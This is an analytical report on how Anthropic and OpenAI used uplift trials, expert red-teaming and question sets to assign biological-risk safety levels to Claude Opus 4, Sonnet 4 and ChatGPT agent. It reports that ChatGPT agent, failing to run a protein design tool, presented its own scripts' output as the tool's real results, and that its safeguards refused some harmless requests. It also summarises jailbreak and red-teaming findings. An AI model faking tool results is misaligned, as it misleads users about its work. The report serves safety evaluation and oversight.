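About 86% of the uncertainty in Opus 4's ratio, measured in squared errors, comes from the control group, because an error of a few points is much larger relative to that group's average of 25% than to the Opus 4 group's 63%. The difference in points is less sensitive to errors in the control average. Opus 4 added 38 points, with a 95% margin of error of 18 or 12 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole gain. Even if the true ratio was not 2.5, the trial is good evidence that people wrote better-scoring plans with Opus 4, provided the groups were comparable to begin with.

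These ranges account only for chance differences in who took part. They leave out grading errors, which are hard to estimate without the rubric. In May, Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on its 33 questions about biological weapons as 18, after reporting it as 17 in February, and acknowledged that human grading made the scores unreliable. That one-question difference is three percentage points, and a shift of that size in the control group's average would have been enough to put Opus 4 over the limit. Graders may also consistently prefer fluent, well-organised plans. If so, the ratio would be too high, and a larger trial would not correct it.

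### Epoch AI's objections to the thresholds

In their June 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg complained that readers could not tell where the limits of 2.8 and 5 came from, because Anthropic had not published the threat analysis behind them. The control group's 25% score was also hard to interpret, because it depended on a rubric that outsiders could not see.

The analysis must have involved a good deal of estimation. Anthropic listed several uncertainties in its threat modelling, including how long someone would need the model to benefit from it, how many potential attackers there are, and how the path to a weapon might become simpler or harder. If the limit of 2.8 depends on estimates like these, it has an error range too, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how wide it is. A better estimate might put the limit at 2, which Opus 4 would exceed, or at 4, which would leave it more room.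 This uncertainty is another reason not to treat 2.53 as a pass, but it also makes the result's closeness to the limit weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

Epoch AI also pointed out that, with a baseline of 25%, a group with the model would have to score 125% to reach a ratio of 5. Scores above 100% may be possible, but Anthropic did not publish the range. If scores stop at 100%, the highest possible ratio in this trial was 4, and no model could have reached the upper limit of 5.

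The most likely explanation is that the limit was meant for a different kind of measurement. Anthropic derived it for a trial under real-world conditions, where a natural measure is how many people succeed. If 2 in 100 people succeeded without a model and 10 in 100 with one, the ratio would be an unremarkable 5. This trial's rubric gave partial credit, so people without Claude averaged 25% even though all their plans would have failed. Starting from such a high score limits how large the ratio can be.

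Partial credit also casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that it was being conservative when it applied similar limits to written plans. The claim is right insofar as a plan is easier to improve than an actual attempt, which makes the trial exaggerate a model's real effect. But partial credit lowers the ratio. A model could multiply a novice's small chance of real success by ten and still achieve a ratio of no more than 4 on the rubric. It is unknown which effect is larger, and whether 2.8 is a cautious limit for this kind of trial.

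The alternative condition, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, is just as unclear. Epoch AI guessed that it might mean the gain divided by the score with the model, although it found the difference between the scores a more natural reading. It could also mean the average score of 80% that Anthropic had set in February as a sign of ASL-3 capability.

| Possible meaning of "raw uplift" | Opus 4's result | Score needed to reach 0.8 |
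|---|---|---|
| Gain divided by the score with the model | 0.60 | 125% |
| Score with the model minus control score | 0.38 | 105% |
| Average score with the model | 0.63 | 80% |

If Epoch AI's guess is right, the condition adds nothing, because a raw uplift of 0.8 is the same as a ratio of 5. From a baseline of 25%, both that ratio and a simple difference of 0.8 would require scores above 100%. A model could have met the condition only if it referred to an average score of 80%, which is a ratio of 3.2. Opus 4 falls short on all three readings. In February, Anthropic had also treated an average score under 50% as a sign that several key steps were wrong. By that measure, Sonnet 4's 42% is reassuring and Opus 4's 63% is not, though the rubric had changed in the meantime.

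### Secrecy and trust

Anthropic considers some of its thresholds and results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons too sensitive to publish, but it shares the full assessment with the outside partners who probe and evaluate its models before release. In its account of the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic explained that it also withheld details of the threats it considers most important, to avoid making attempts at misuse more likely. This argument is strong for the rubric, because a list of the points a good plan must contain, weighted by importance, would be useful to the people Anthropic is worried about.

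Epoch AI accepted part of this argument but doubted that it explained every omission. It gave the example of the range of possible scores, which would not help an attacker. An attacker would also gain nothing from knowing what "±" meant, exactly how many people were in each group, how they were assigned, or whether the graders knew who had used Claude. Anthropic could have given all of this in a few lines, and readers could then have calculated the uncertainty without guessing.

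Without such details, outsiders must largely take the result on trust. Epoch AI argued that developers have a reason to test too little or report too little, because finding danger brings extra work and delay, and that third-party tests may therefore deserve more confidence. This suspicion does not fit Opus 4 very well, because Anthropic accepted the more demanding safeguards even though the ratio was below its own published limit and it could have presented that as a pass. The suspicion is more relevant to Sonnet 4, whose lower score supported a release under the older protections.

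No one could check the result against another company's model. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI companies and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. Epoch AI considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly comparable in ability to Claude Opus 4, but said nobody knew how it would do in Anthropic's trial.

Despite these objections, Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its ASL-3 protections. It reasoned that existing tests of all kinds are too weak either to show that a model can help amateurs make biological weapons or to rule it out.

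### From a better plan to a working weapon

Anthropic conceded that written trials have weaknesses, and Epoch AI also pointed out that making a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. The plans may have covered how to get access to one, but describing this is much easier than doing it. In September 2025, Anthropic claimed only that its trials showed a model could plausibly give a malicious non-expert better help than other sources do, which is a fair reading of the evidence.

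Every plan in the trial contained at least one critical failure, whether or not its writer had used Opus 4. The trial therefore found no uplift in the outcome that matters most, a plan without a critical failure, and this is the best argument that the model was still below the CBRN-3 threshold.

But failure by everyone in a small group does not rule out occasional success. If one in ten people could write a sound plan with Opus 4, all nine people in a group would fail about 39% of the time. Even if one in four could do it, all nine would fail about 8% of the time. A real attacker would also have far longer than two days to find and correct mistakes. The trial ended when participants handed in their plans, so it cannot show whether a novice would recognise these mistakes.

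How close the plans came to working therefore depends on which mistakes remained. A plan with one fatal error and a plan with ten would both fail, but a short conversation with an expert or a slightly better model might be enough to fix the first. The uplift ratio does not show whether Opus 4 could have corrected a mistake if the participant had asked, or would have repeated it every time. To find out, someone who already knows the right answer has to ask the model.

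## What did expert red-teaming add to Anthropic's decision?

The uplift trial did not show whether Claude would have given novices the right answers if they had asked better questions. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte could ask those questions and judge the answers. They concluded that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a biological weapon, although it still made critical errors, and that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to matter. Both conclusions matched the trial's results, but Deloitte had also graded the trial, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

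### Three days of conversation

Anthropic had Deloitte staff with extensive biosecurity experience hold long conversations with the models over three days. They worked through scenarios in which an adversary needs help with a hard specialist problem, looking for where an attacker would get stuck and how the model failed. They used both helpful-only and standard versions, but Anthropic did not report separate findings for the two, so it is unclear how much of the dangerous help came from models with ordinary safety training.

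The expert red-teamers had no numerical limit to apply, so they wrote a detailed report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. This question is closer to Anthropic's decision than an uplift ratio, because someone still has to work out how much danger a ratio of 2.53 implies. But answering it requires guessing how well the older ASL-2 protections would hold, in addition to the usual guesses about novices. Anthropic summarised the findings in three sentences, so outsiders cannot see which of these guesses mattered most.

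Three days is also fairly short. Anthropic had argued in *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* that specialists need to spend a total of 100 hours or more with a model to understand what it can do. With eight-hour days, that would take at least five testers, or nine if they divided their time equally between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic did not say how many there were. Epoch AI complained that developers often leave out who did the red-teaming and whether the testers did enough to draw out a model's abilities. The short time matters more for Sonnet 4, because another week might have turned up more. With Opus 4, the testers found something worrying anyway.

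### Better help, but not at every step

According to Anthropic, outside testers got more accurate and complete answers from Opus 4 on some topics related to biological weapons, but the model did poorly on other key parts of the pathway. Sonnet 4 performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly worse than Opus 4. Both new models made critical errors that would have prevented success "for many actors".

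The last three words are new. Deloitte had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same way in February. Anthropic reported then that the model's errors would have prevented real-world success, without limiting this to many actors. The change may not mean much, since the new wording also covers Sonnet 4, which Anthropic cleared. A more significant difference is that in February Anthropic stated the conclusion that the model did not warrant ASL-3 protections. For Opus 4, it described increased risk in parts of the pathway but never said whether Deloitte thought a release without the safeguards would be too dangerous.

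The baseline for "increased" is also unclear. It is presumably earlier versions of Claude, whereas the CBRN-3 threshold compares a model with the online resources available in 2023. A model could be much better than its predecessor and still add little to what a patient novice could find by searching.

Opus 4 could increase the risk and still make critical errors because acquiring a weapon takes many steps. If there are five steps and a novice has a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises the chance to 90% at three of the steps and doesn't help with the other two, the overall chance becomes 18%, almost six times as high. If novices instead succeed only 1% of the time at one of the steps where the model doesn't help, the overall chance still rises almost sixfold, but only from 0.06% to 0.36%. In both cases, the ratio is above Anthropic's upper limit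 of 5 for uplift under real-world conditions, but in the second nearly everyone would still fail. Deloitte's findings, as Anthropic published them, are consistent with either case.

The errors also help to explain why every plan in the trial had critical failures. Since the specialists met critical errors too, some of the failures probably came from the model. If Opus 4 had answered the specialists without serious mistakes, the novices would probably have caused most of the failures themselves, and a little practice with the model might have removed them. This is the most reassuring thing the red-teaming added about Opus 4, though it would be more reassuring if Anthropic had said whether the model corrected itself when an expert challenged it.

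Anthropic also cited a more general impression from some of its outside red-teaming partners. When it explained the new safeguards, it wrote that these partners said Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". In the system card, it wrote "several" partners instead of "some". Anthropic did not name them, describe the difference, or say whether all of them were testing biology. People who have probed many models may well notice a change that a fixed test would miss, such as a model that keeps track of a long project. But a different model is not necessarily more dangerous, and without an example, outsiders cannot judge how much weight to give the remark.

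### How the evidence fitted together

The table shows the main results for both models, with Deloitte's part in each.

| Evidence | Anthropic's limits | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Deloitte's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8 or less is acceptable | 2.53 | 1.70 | Graded the plans |
| Expert red-teaming | No fixed limit | Substantially more risk in parts of the pathway; critical errors remain | Some improvement, but no significant increase in harm; critical errors remain | Did the testing |
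| Long-form virology task 1 | Below 0.5 rules out; above 0.8 counts towards ruling in | 0.83 | 0.55 | Helped develop it |
| Long-form virology task 2 | As for task 1 | 0.72 | 0.635 | Helped develop it |
| Knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Wrote the questions |
| Decision | | ASL-3, as a precaution | ASL-2 | |

In the virology tasks, the model works alone, with software tools, on the planning and laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on the first task and scored in the inconclusive range on the second. Anthropic said these scores increased its concern, but did not treat them as proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

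That caution was reasonable, because the scoring was generous. Anthropic labelled the first score "max of 5", which normally means the best of five attempts, and the second "pass@5", which normally means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. Such scoring is less suitable for showing that a model is dangerous, because a novice with five answers would not know which to trust. Anthropic made the same argument about another biology test, where it used the average score instead.

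Sonnet 4 scored above 0.5 on both tasks, so the tasks did not rule it out. Anthropic wrote only that it believed Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in mark, which is true, but its policy called for a clear margin. The additional evidence in Sonnet 4's favour came mainly from the trial and from Deloitte's specialists.

These scores also cannot be compared with February's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on a similar task then, higher than either of Sonnet 4's scores, yet Anthropic found that Sonnet 4 did slightly better than 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic must have changed the tasks or the scoring in between, as Deloitte changed the trial's rubric.

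The knowledge questions are the only result in the table that doesn't separate the two models, and Anthropic considered their hand-graded scores unreliable. If each question is a separate trial, chance would typically move a score of 17 by about three questions, so the test can't rank models that are one question apart. But 17 is ten questions short of the limit, too large a gap for this kind of chance to explain. Unreliable scoring is therefore a good reason to ignore small differences between models, but the distance of both models from the limit still matters.

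For Opus 4, this was the clearest evidence in favour of the weaker safeguards, but Anthropic did not let it outweigh the other evidence. The likely justification is that the limit compares the model with specialists with doctorates, and a novice could gain a great deal from a model that knows less than those specialists.

Anthropic discounted other tests because they had become too easy. It considered SecureBio's multiple-choice virology test saturated. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the virologists' average of 22.1%, and Sonnet 4 scored lower than 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had also already stopped using LAB-Bench to rule out risk. Opus 4 reached the human baseline on three of the four LAB-Bench tasks but fell well short on the fourth, which tests whether a model can read scientific figures.

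Anthropic published no formula for combining these results. Its Frontier Red Team, which runs the tests, wrote a report that another internal team then criticised. After Deloitte's report, Anthropic again sought expert judgement by consulting outside experts on the final results. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy, then made the decision.

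Anthropic listed stronger performance on tasks about acquiring viruses, "more concerning behavior in expert red-teaming sessions", and better tool use in long tasks when it explained how Opus 4 differed from Sonnet 4. It did not mention the uplift trial there, although it had said the trial's result was too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Elsewhere it emphasised the trial. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the trials showed a "significantly greater" level of performance than Google search or earlier models. Anthropic's September 2025 explanation of its concern about biological weapons described the trial at some length and did not mention Deloitte's conversations with the model. The only reason for the difference may be that a trial with a control group is easier to explain to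 the public.

The red-teaming probably mattered more to Sonnet 4's release than to Opus 4's classification. For Opus 4, the trial, the specialists and the virology tasks all supported the same conclusion, and Anthropic would probably have reached the same decision without any one of them. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had already decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not established that they were necessary. It had made no such decision about Sonnet 4. Without Deloitte's report, the case for releasing Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 would have rested on a small trial of an earlier version, two inconclusive virology tasks, and questions that Anthropic itself considered unreliable. Anthropic had revised the system card twice by September 2025 and listed no change to the biological results for either model.

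### One firm behind most of the evidence

Deloitte took part in every test in the table. Anthropic also consulted Deloitte staff, along with SecureBio and others, on how an attack might unfold, so Deloitte helped decide which dangers to look for. SecureBio and Signature Science also worked on the virology tasks, but Deloitte was the only firm named as taking part in the grading of the trial or the ASL-3 red-teaming.

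When two tests agree, they are normally better evidence than one, but the second adds less if both tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that the trial and the specialists each raise an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. After one alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 73%. If their errors are unrelated, a second alarm raises this to 88%. If each has the same alarm rates but a shared mistake sets off both alarms in a fifth of all cases, whether or not the model is dangerous, the second alarm raises the chance only to 75%.

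At Deloitte, such a mistake could easily have affected both tests. If its staff thought a step was a major obstacle when novices can get past it by searching the web, the rubric would give that step many points. Participants with Claude would collect these points more often, and the trial would show a large uplift. The red-teamers would ask about the same step, get a good answer, and report increased risk. Both results would be too high for the same reason, but their agreement would look like confirmation.

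The two tests were still partly independent. Chance differences between the trial's small groups would not have affected what the specialists got from the model, so their report is useful evidence that the trial's result was not just luck. Deloitte's own knowledge questions also showed no difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so using one firm did not guarantee agreement. How much the two tests' errors overlapped depends on details Anthropic left out, such as whether the same people graded the plans and questioned the model, and whether they had seen the trial's scores before writing their report.

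The independence problem casts more doubt on Anthropic's decision to clear Sonnet 4 than on its decision to restrict Opus 4. If Deloitte overrated the danger, Anthropic gave Opus 4 safeguards it did not need, which was wasteful but safe. Underrating a kind of help that Sonnet 4 was good at, such as spotting why a procedure had failed, would be a worse error. The rubric would give that help few points, the specialists would think little of it, and Anthropic would release the model with weaker protections based on two results with the same flaw.

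The best outside check was probably the independent assessments that two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, made before release. Anthropic published none of their findings, and Opus 4 was the only model it mentioned them testing. A cheaper check would have been for another firm to grade some of the same plans without knowing which participants had used Claude. If its scores had shown a similar uplift, readers would have had less reason to worry about Deloitte's rubric and grading.

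### Ruling out ASL-4 without a trial

Anthropic's policy also required it to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards. The ASL-4 threshold covers help to state programmes with moderate resources, such as help with designing novel weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. Anthropic ran no uplift trial for this threshold. It relied on two sets of automated tasks and one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity, who spent two days questioning several helpful-only versions of the model.

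The specialist judged whether the model would meaningfully help experts develop novel biological threats, again without a fixed limit. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 gave some uplift in at least one place but was unlikely to help experts enough to raise serious concern. The specialist found Opus 4 about as capable overall as a helpful-only version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This appears to conflict with the findings of the partners who considered Opus 4 unlike any model they had tested. The most plausible explanation is that the experts were testing for different things. A model can become much better at guiding a beginner through known material without having better ideas for someone who already knows it. If so, the two findings are compatible, and the results of expert red-teaming depend on which user the expert has in mind.

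The automated tasks added only modest support. On SecureBio's questions about creatively engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 (±0.08) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41 (±0.1). Anthropic treated the similar scores as weak evidence of safety, because nobody knew what score would be dangerous and both models were well above the 10% that SecureBio expected of human experts. All models scored clearly below the rule-out mark on four of six computational biology tasks. On the other two, many answers passed that mark, though Anthropic found that models could score well on some of the tasks by looking up or remembering published results.

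Much of this case depends on a comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic warned that comparing each model with the previous one can hide a gradual approach to a threshold, so it did not treat the creative biology questions as strong evidence against ASL-4. The specialist's report has a similar weakness, since its reassurance depends partly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet having been far from the threshold. In February, Anthropic listed six kinds of biological test for that model but described none of them as a test for ASL-4.

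Anthropic thus accepted expert judgement without a trial when it believed the model was far from the threshold and the tasks gave no strong evidence otherwise. Close to the CBRN-3 threshold, it wanted a trial as well. Apart from cost, this makes sense because CBRN-3 concerns novices, whose experience a specialist can only imagine, while ASL-4 concerns people with advanced skills. A specialist is much more like those users and can judge directly whether the model offers anything new. A trial for ASL-4 would need groups of scientists with similar expertise and a task hard enough to challenge them. Even so, one person cannot represent a state programme, where many specialists work together for years, and another expert might have asked about an area where Opus 4 would have surprised them.

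Anthropic departed from this approach for at least one later model, whose system card lists an ASL-4 virology uplift trial alongside expert red-teaming and further red-teaming with CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. But MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from 2026, found that Anthropic still relied mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts when it concluded that the model had not reached a similar threshold, which concerns help for well-resourced teams developing novel weapons.

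## How did expert testing inform OpenAI's High classification of ChatGPT agent?

OpenAI relied on specialists even more than Anthropic did. It ran its only test with novices on a pre-release version of the product, so its evidence about the model without safeguards came from question sets and experts. On the question sets, ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3, which OpenAI had not classified as High. The experts found that ChatGPT agent had some abilities o3 lacked. However, they expected people with laboratory experience to benefit most, and OpenAI's threshold concerns novices.

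Three groups of specialists tested what the model could do.

| Testers | Time | Version of the model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity | 3–5 hours each | Helpful-only | About 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried |
| Eight SecureBio staff | About 10 hours of open probing by two virologists; no figure for the rest | Helpful-only | Roughly equal to o3, but better on tasks that need many sources |
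| Biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science | No figure | Without safeguards | No conversation rated Critical |

### Seven experts and a survey

OpenAI's framework divides capability tests into automated tests, which are run on every covered model, and "deep dives", which check what the automated tests seem to show. Expert red-teaming is one kind of deep dive. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI invited seven people with professional and academic backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity, who together spent 21 to 35 hours with the model. That is well below the 100 hours or more that Anthropic had once recommended.

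Some of the experts' tasks were agentic, meaning the model had to take actions, such as operating biological design software. Others only needed a good answer, for example about why a laboratory protocol had failed. Afterwards, they rated the model in a survey and compared it with other models and resources they knew.

On tasks that only needed an answer, the model performed on average like a subject-matter expert. It did worse on the agentic tasks, and OpenAI thought incomplete responses and technical glitches might be the reason. If so, the weakness is not very reassuring, because a software update could remove it without changing the model's knowledge.

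OpenAI called the 7.7 an average success rate, but it is a rating on a scale from 1 to 10, so it doesn't mean the model succeeded 77% of the time. The company gave no separate ratings for the two kinds of task. It also gave no rating for o3 or an ordinary web search on the same scale, so the figure doesn't show what the model added. The survey asked for comparisons, but OpenAI published no scores from that part.

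### Large help, for the wrong people

The experts thought that ChatGPT agent could significantly increase its users' capabilities. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience and judgement. For them, the model might reduce days of research to minutes.

The experts were less worried about beginners. An undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skills and the judgement to evaluate the model's answers. Some of those answers contained incorrect details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts thought the real threat would come from a resourceful novice willing to persist.

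This result is hard to apply to a threshold about novices. If a novice is someone like that undergraduate, the experts found the greatest uplift among people the threshold doesn't cover. But OpenAI's definition of a novice sets no upper limit on technical background, so a graduate student could arguably qualify too. If so, the experts came close to describing a model that meets the High threshold. OpenAI did not explain which interpretation it used.

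The errors also provide less protection than they first appear to. OpenAI assumes in its analysis of possible attacks that someone would have to use the model for weeks or months, so a delay of a few months might not make a determined person give up. But the same error might hinder a beginner more, because they may blame their own technique and repeat the mistake, whereas someone with experience may realise after a failed attempt that the instructions were wrong.

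The threshold concerns how much better the same beginner would do with the model than without it. Suppose a beginner had a 1% chance of success within a year without the model, and a 5% chance with it, despite losing four months to bad advice. The model would be unreliable but would still make success five times as likely. The experts' remark about persistence suggests they had something like this in mind.

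Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that without safeguards ChatGPT agent could offer advice "closer to a subject matter expert" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). He based this on the company's evaluations and on external experts, but said OpenAI couldn't be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm.

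### What SecureBio found beyond o3

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared the agent with o3 to find out whether it could answer questions that o3 could not. Its staff picked hard questions, which o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs, and control questions, which o3 had always answered correctly. At least one human expert had answered each question correctly.

On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the agent did no better than o3. It answered the 10 control questions but failed the 15 hard ones. Matching o3 is still a high level of performance, because o3 had scored 43.8% on the full test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 beat 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties.

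The agent did better on World-Class Biology, SecureBio's unpublished set of questions that only a few scientists could answer. SecureBio chose ten that o3 usually got wrong and that required a thorough literature search. The answer could be in one publication or spread across several. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

With only ten questions, chance could explain the result. If the agent had o3's 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would still get four or more right about 5% of the time. SecureBio's choice of questions also favoured the agent, since some of o3's failures may have been bad luck that another model would not share. But SecureBio had chosen the hard virology questions in a similar way, and the agent gained nothing on those. The improvement is therefore probably real, and probably limited to questions where searching helps.

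Two other question sets, on human pathogens and molecular biology, produced almost no usable evidence because the agent's behaviour apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. It stopped running long sequences of searches, reasoning and code, and instead answered after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on the selected questions fell below o3's. The product was not working as intended, so these scores are weak evidence of what it could do when working properly. OpenAI reported no repeat of the tests, although detailed knowledge of human pathogens is among the abilities that matter most for the classification.

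SecureBio also gave the agent three longer tasks:

- It designed DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique, with a perfect score in nearly every run.
- It partly completed a computer-based task about acquiring a pathogen, and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models.
- It could not install or run a protein design tool, so it wrote its own substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results. SecureBio had seen o3 do this too.

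The third result is the most relevant to novices, because they would have little reason to doubt the output, while a specialist might notice that it was invented.

Two of SecureBio's virologists, with six and ten years of practical experience with dangerous human viruses, then probed the model freely for about ten hours. They found that it gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. It could also handle connected requests for background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in one conversation. They thought this provided a clearer path to harm.

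The agent's ability to handle a whole chain of tasks is probably the strongest expert evidence that it could help a novice, because it leaves the novice less to work out. SecureBio described some of the agent's abilities as qualitatively new and particularly useful to a malicious user. However, SecureBio's testers already knew which chain of tasks to request.

### The question sets and the Critical threshold

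ChatGPT agent scored close to o3 on OpenAI's own question sets. Both models scored above 20% on long-form questions about each of the five stages of making a biological threat. The agent did no better than earlier models on questions with images about troubleshooting virology experiments, though all of them beat the human average of 40%. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, every model scored between the 80th-percentile expert and the experts' consensus, as deep research had in February.

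The agent scored higher than any other model on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates. OpenAI's earlier system card for o3 had reported 43% for o3 with browsing, just above that median. OpenAI later lowered the o3 figure after further work to exclude answers that the model could have found online. Whether a model scores above or below the median expert on this test can therefore depend on how thoroughly OpenAI excludes such answers.

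OpenAI said that an incremental improvement over models already "on the cusp" informed its decision, and it also argued that small improvements add up. Most of the public evidence of improvement comes from SecureBio's tests. Apart from those tests, outsiders have only a best score on one question set and the seven experts' ratings, which OpenAI did not compare with ratings for o3.

Signature Science's experts instead designed scenarios to test whether the model, without its safeguards, could help create new biological threats. They found that it could effectively summarise the published literature but added little to existing resources for designing a threat that was new, feasible and dangerous. They rated none of their conversations Critical.

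In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical, the level above High, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a regulated or new threat without human help once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI would then have to stop developing the model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Signature Science's result therefore gave OpenAI a reason to continue development, but did not help it decide whether the model was High. In June, Johannes Heidecke had already said that entirely new threats were not yet the concern, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). Signature Science judged its conversations against OpenAI's risk thresholds, but the company did not report whether the experts rated any of them High, which would have been more useful for this decision.

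### How experts changed the safeguards

Experts also helped OpenAI decide what to protect against. The company consulted specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, including some from SecureBio, and worked out with them how different attackers might proceed. They marked a step as critical if many kinds of attacker would face it, failing at it would stop or badly delay them, and AI could play a central part in getting past it. OpenAI used these steps to decide which requests the model should refuse and which answers its monitoring systems should block.

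This work led OpenAI to concentrate on two pathways. In the first, which is the High threshold, a model helps novices make and use known biological threats. In the second, which the experts identified, a model directly helps other experts with known threats. NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological dangers, lists both in *Risky Business* as main ways someone could misuse the agent.

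OpenAI's thresholds don't cover the second pathway, in which an expert wants help with a known threat. High covers helping novices create known threats, and the part of Critical that concerns human users covers helping experts create new ones.

The gap was fairly new. OpenAI had rated earlier models Medium for helping experts with known threats, but in April 2025 it removed the Low and Medium levels from its framework, saying they had played no operational part in its work. The experts drew attention again to a kind of help that OpenAI had been reporting for months, and this time the company added safeguards against it.

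The second pathway also fits the expert testing better than the first. The seven experts had expected the most uplift for people with laboratory experience, some of whom would count as experts rather than novices. This was weak evidence that the model had crossed the High threshold, but good evidence for protections that also apply to skilled users. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with making weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. These rules inconvenience legitimate scientists, and OpenAI planned a programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version.

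The quality of these choices depends on whether the experts correctly identified the steps that stop real attackers. A month before the launch, OpenAI admitted in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its capability assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. SecureBio helped shape the threat model, wrote some of the question sets and tested the agent, so a mistaken assumption by SecureBio could have affected all three. Deloitte's role at Anthropic posed a similar problem, although OpenAI also had the opinions of the seven experts and Signature Science.

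### The sixteen red-teamers

VentureBeat credited the classification to the wrong experts, reporting that OpenAI classified the agent as High in response to the findings of the sixteen red-teamers with doctorates. It also credited them with Signature Science's finding that the model could synthesise published literature on creating biological threats.

The sixteen experts tested the safeguards, which then included early versions of the monitoring systems. Each chose a rubric based on one of the routes to a weapon in OpenAI's threat model and tried to score as high as possible. Of their 179 submissions, they considered 110 unsafe. They considered the other 69 safe but worth reviewing, and in 25 of these the model had refused a harmless request.

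OpenAI did not cite these results as a reason for the classification, but it did use some of the red-teamers' hardest prompts to test the agent's protections. With its safety training alone, the agent responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, so OpenAI's other systems had to catch the unsafe responses.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had 40 hours for its tests and found three partial weaknesses over two weeks. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks. VentureBeat also wrote, mistakenly, that the sixteen red-teamers had the 40 hours and found the seven attacks. The confusion is understandable because the system card describes several groups of testers, and sixteen is both the number of red-teamers and the number of their submissions that exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds.

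### No stated mark for High

AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, raised a more serious objection. Its post *ChatGPT Agent* said it was very unclear how OpenAI translated test results into risk, or which results would worry the company. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* had made the same complaint about OpenAI's earlier statement that its models were "on the cusp".

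AI Lab Watch agreed that ChatGPT agent might give novices meaningful help, but argued that OpenAI had never ruled this out for o3 either, given how many virologists o3 had outscored. In June, OpenAI still placed o3 below the High threshold. That may have been right, but OpenAI then applied stronger safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which SecureBio found roughly equal to o3 on many tasks. OpenAI did not explain which differences between the two models had mattered.

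OpenAI does not seem to have answered the objection directly. Its closest answer is its framework's requirement that each automated test have an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to show that a model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI did not list these scores in the system card or report whether the agent had reached any of them. It also never said that beating the experts' baselines would make a model High, though they might seem natural choices for these scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the framework does not describe the tests in detail.

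The Safety Advisory Group can reasonably judge the evidence as a whole when a test may be flawed or when an expert notices something that no test covers, as with SecureBio's observation about connected tasks. However, outsiders can't easily check such a judgement unless the company explains how much each piece of evidence counted. OpenAI named the considerations but did not explain how it weighed the seven experts' enthusiasm about experienced users against their doubts about beginners.

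At the launch, OpenAI safety researcher Keren Gu defined High more loosely, writing that a model qualifies if it "could significantly lower barriers to bio misuse—even if risk isn't certain" (quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT Agent Is Standing By*). The expert evidence was probably enough to meet that definition. The framework's wording is stricter because it requires that the model provide help that enables novices to create a threat. Gu's definition makes the decision easier to understand, but it also makes it harder to say what evidence would have kept the model below High.

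OpenAI did not publish a limit in advance, so readers could not tell whether ChatGPT agent was just below OpenAI's limit, just above it, or some way past it. Anthropic's limit for Opus 4 was public, so readers could see how close the result was and question Anthropic's reasoning. That limit did not settle how to classify Opus 4, and a published limit would not have settled how to classify ChatGPT agent either.

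## Why did OpenAI's test with novices not settle the classification?

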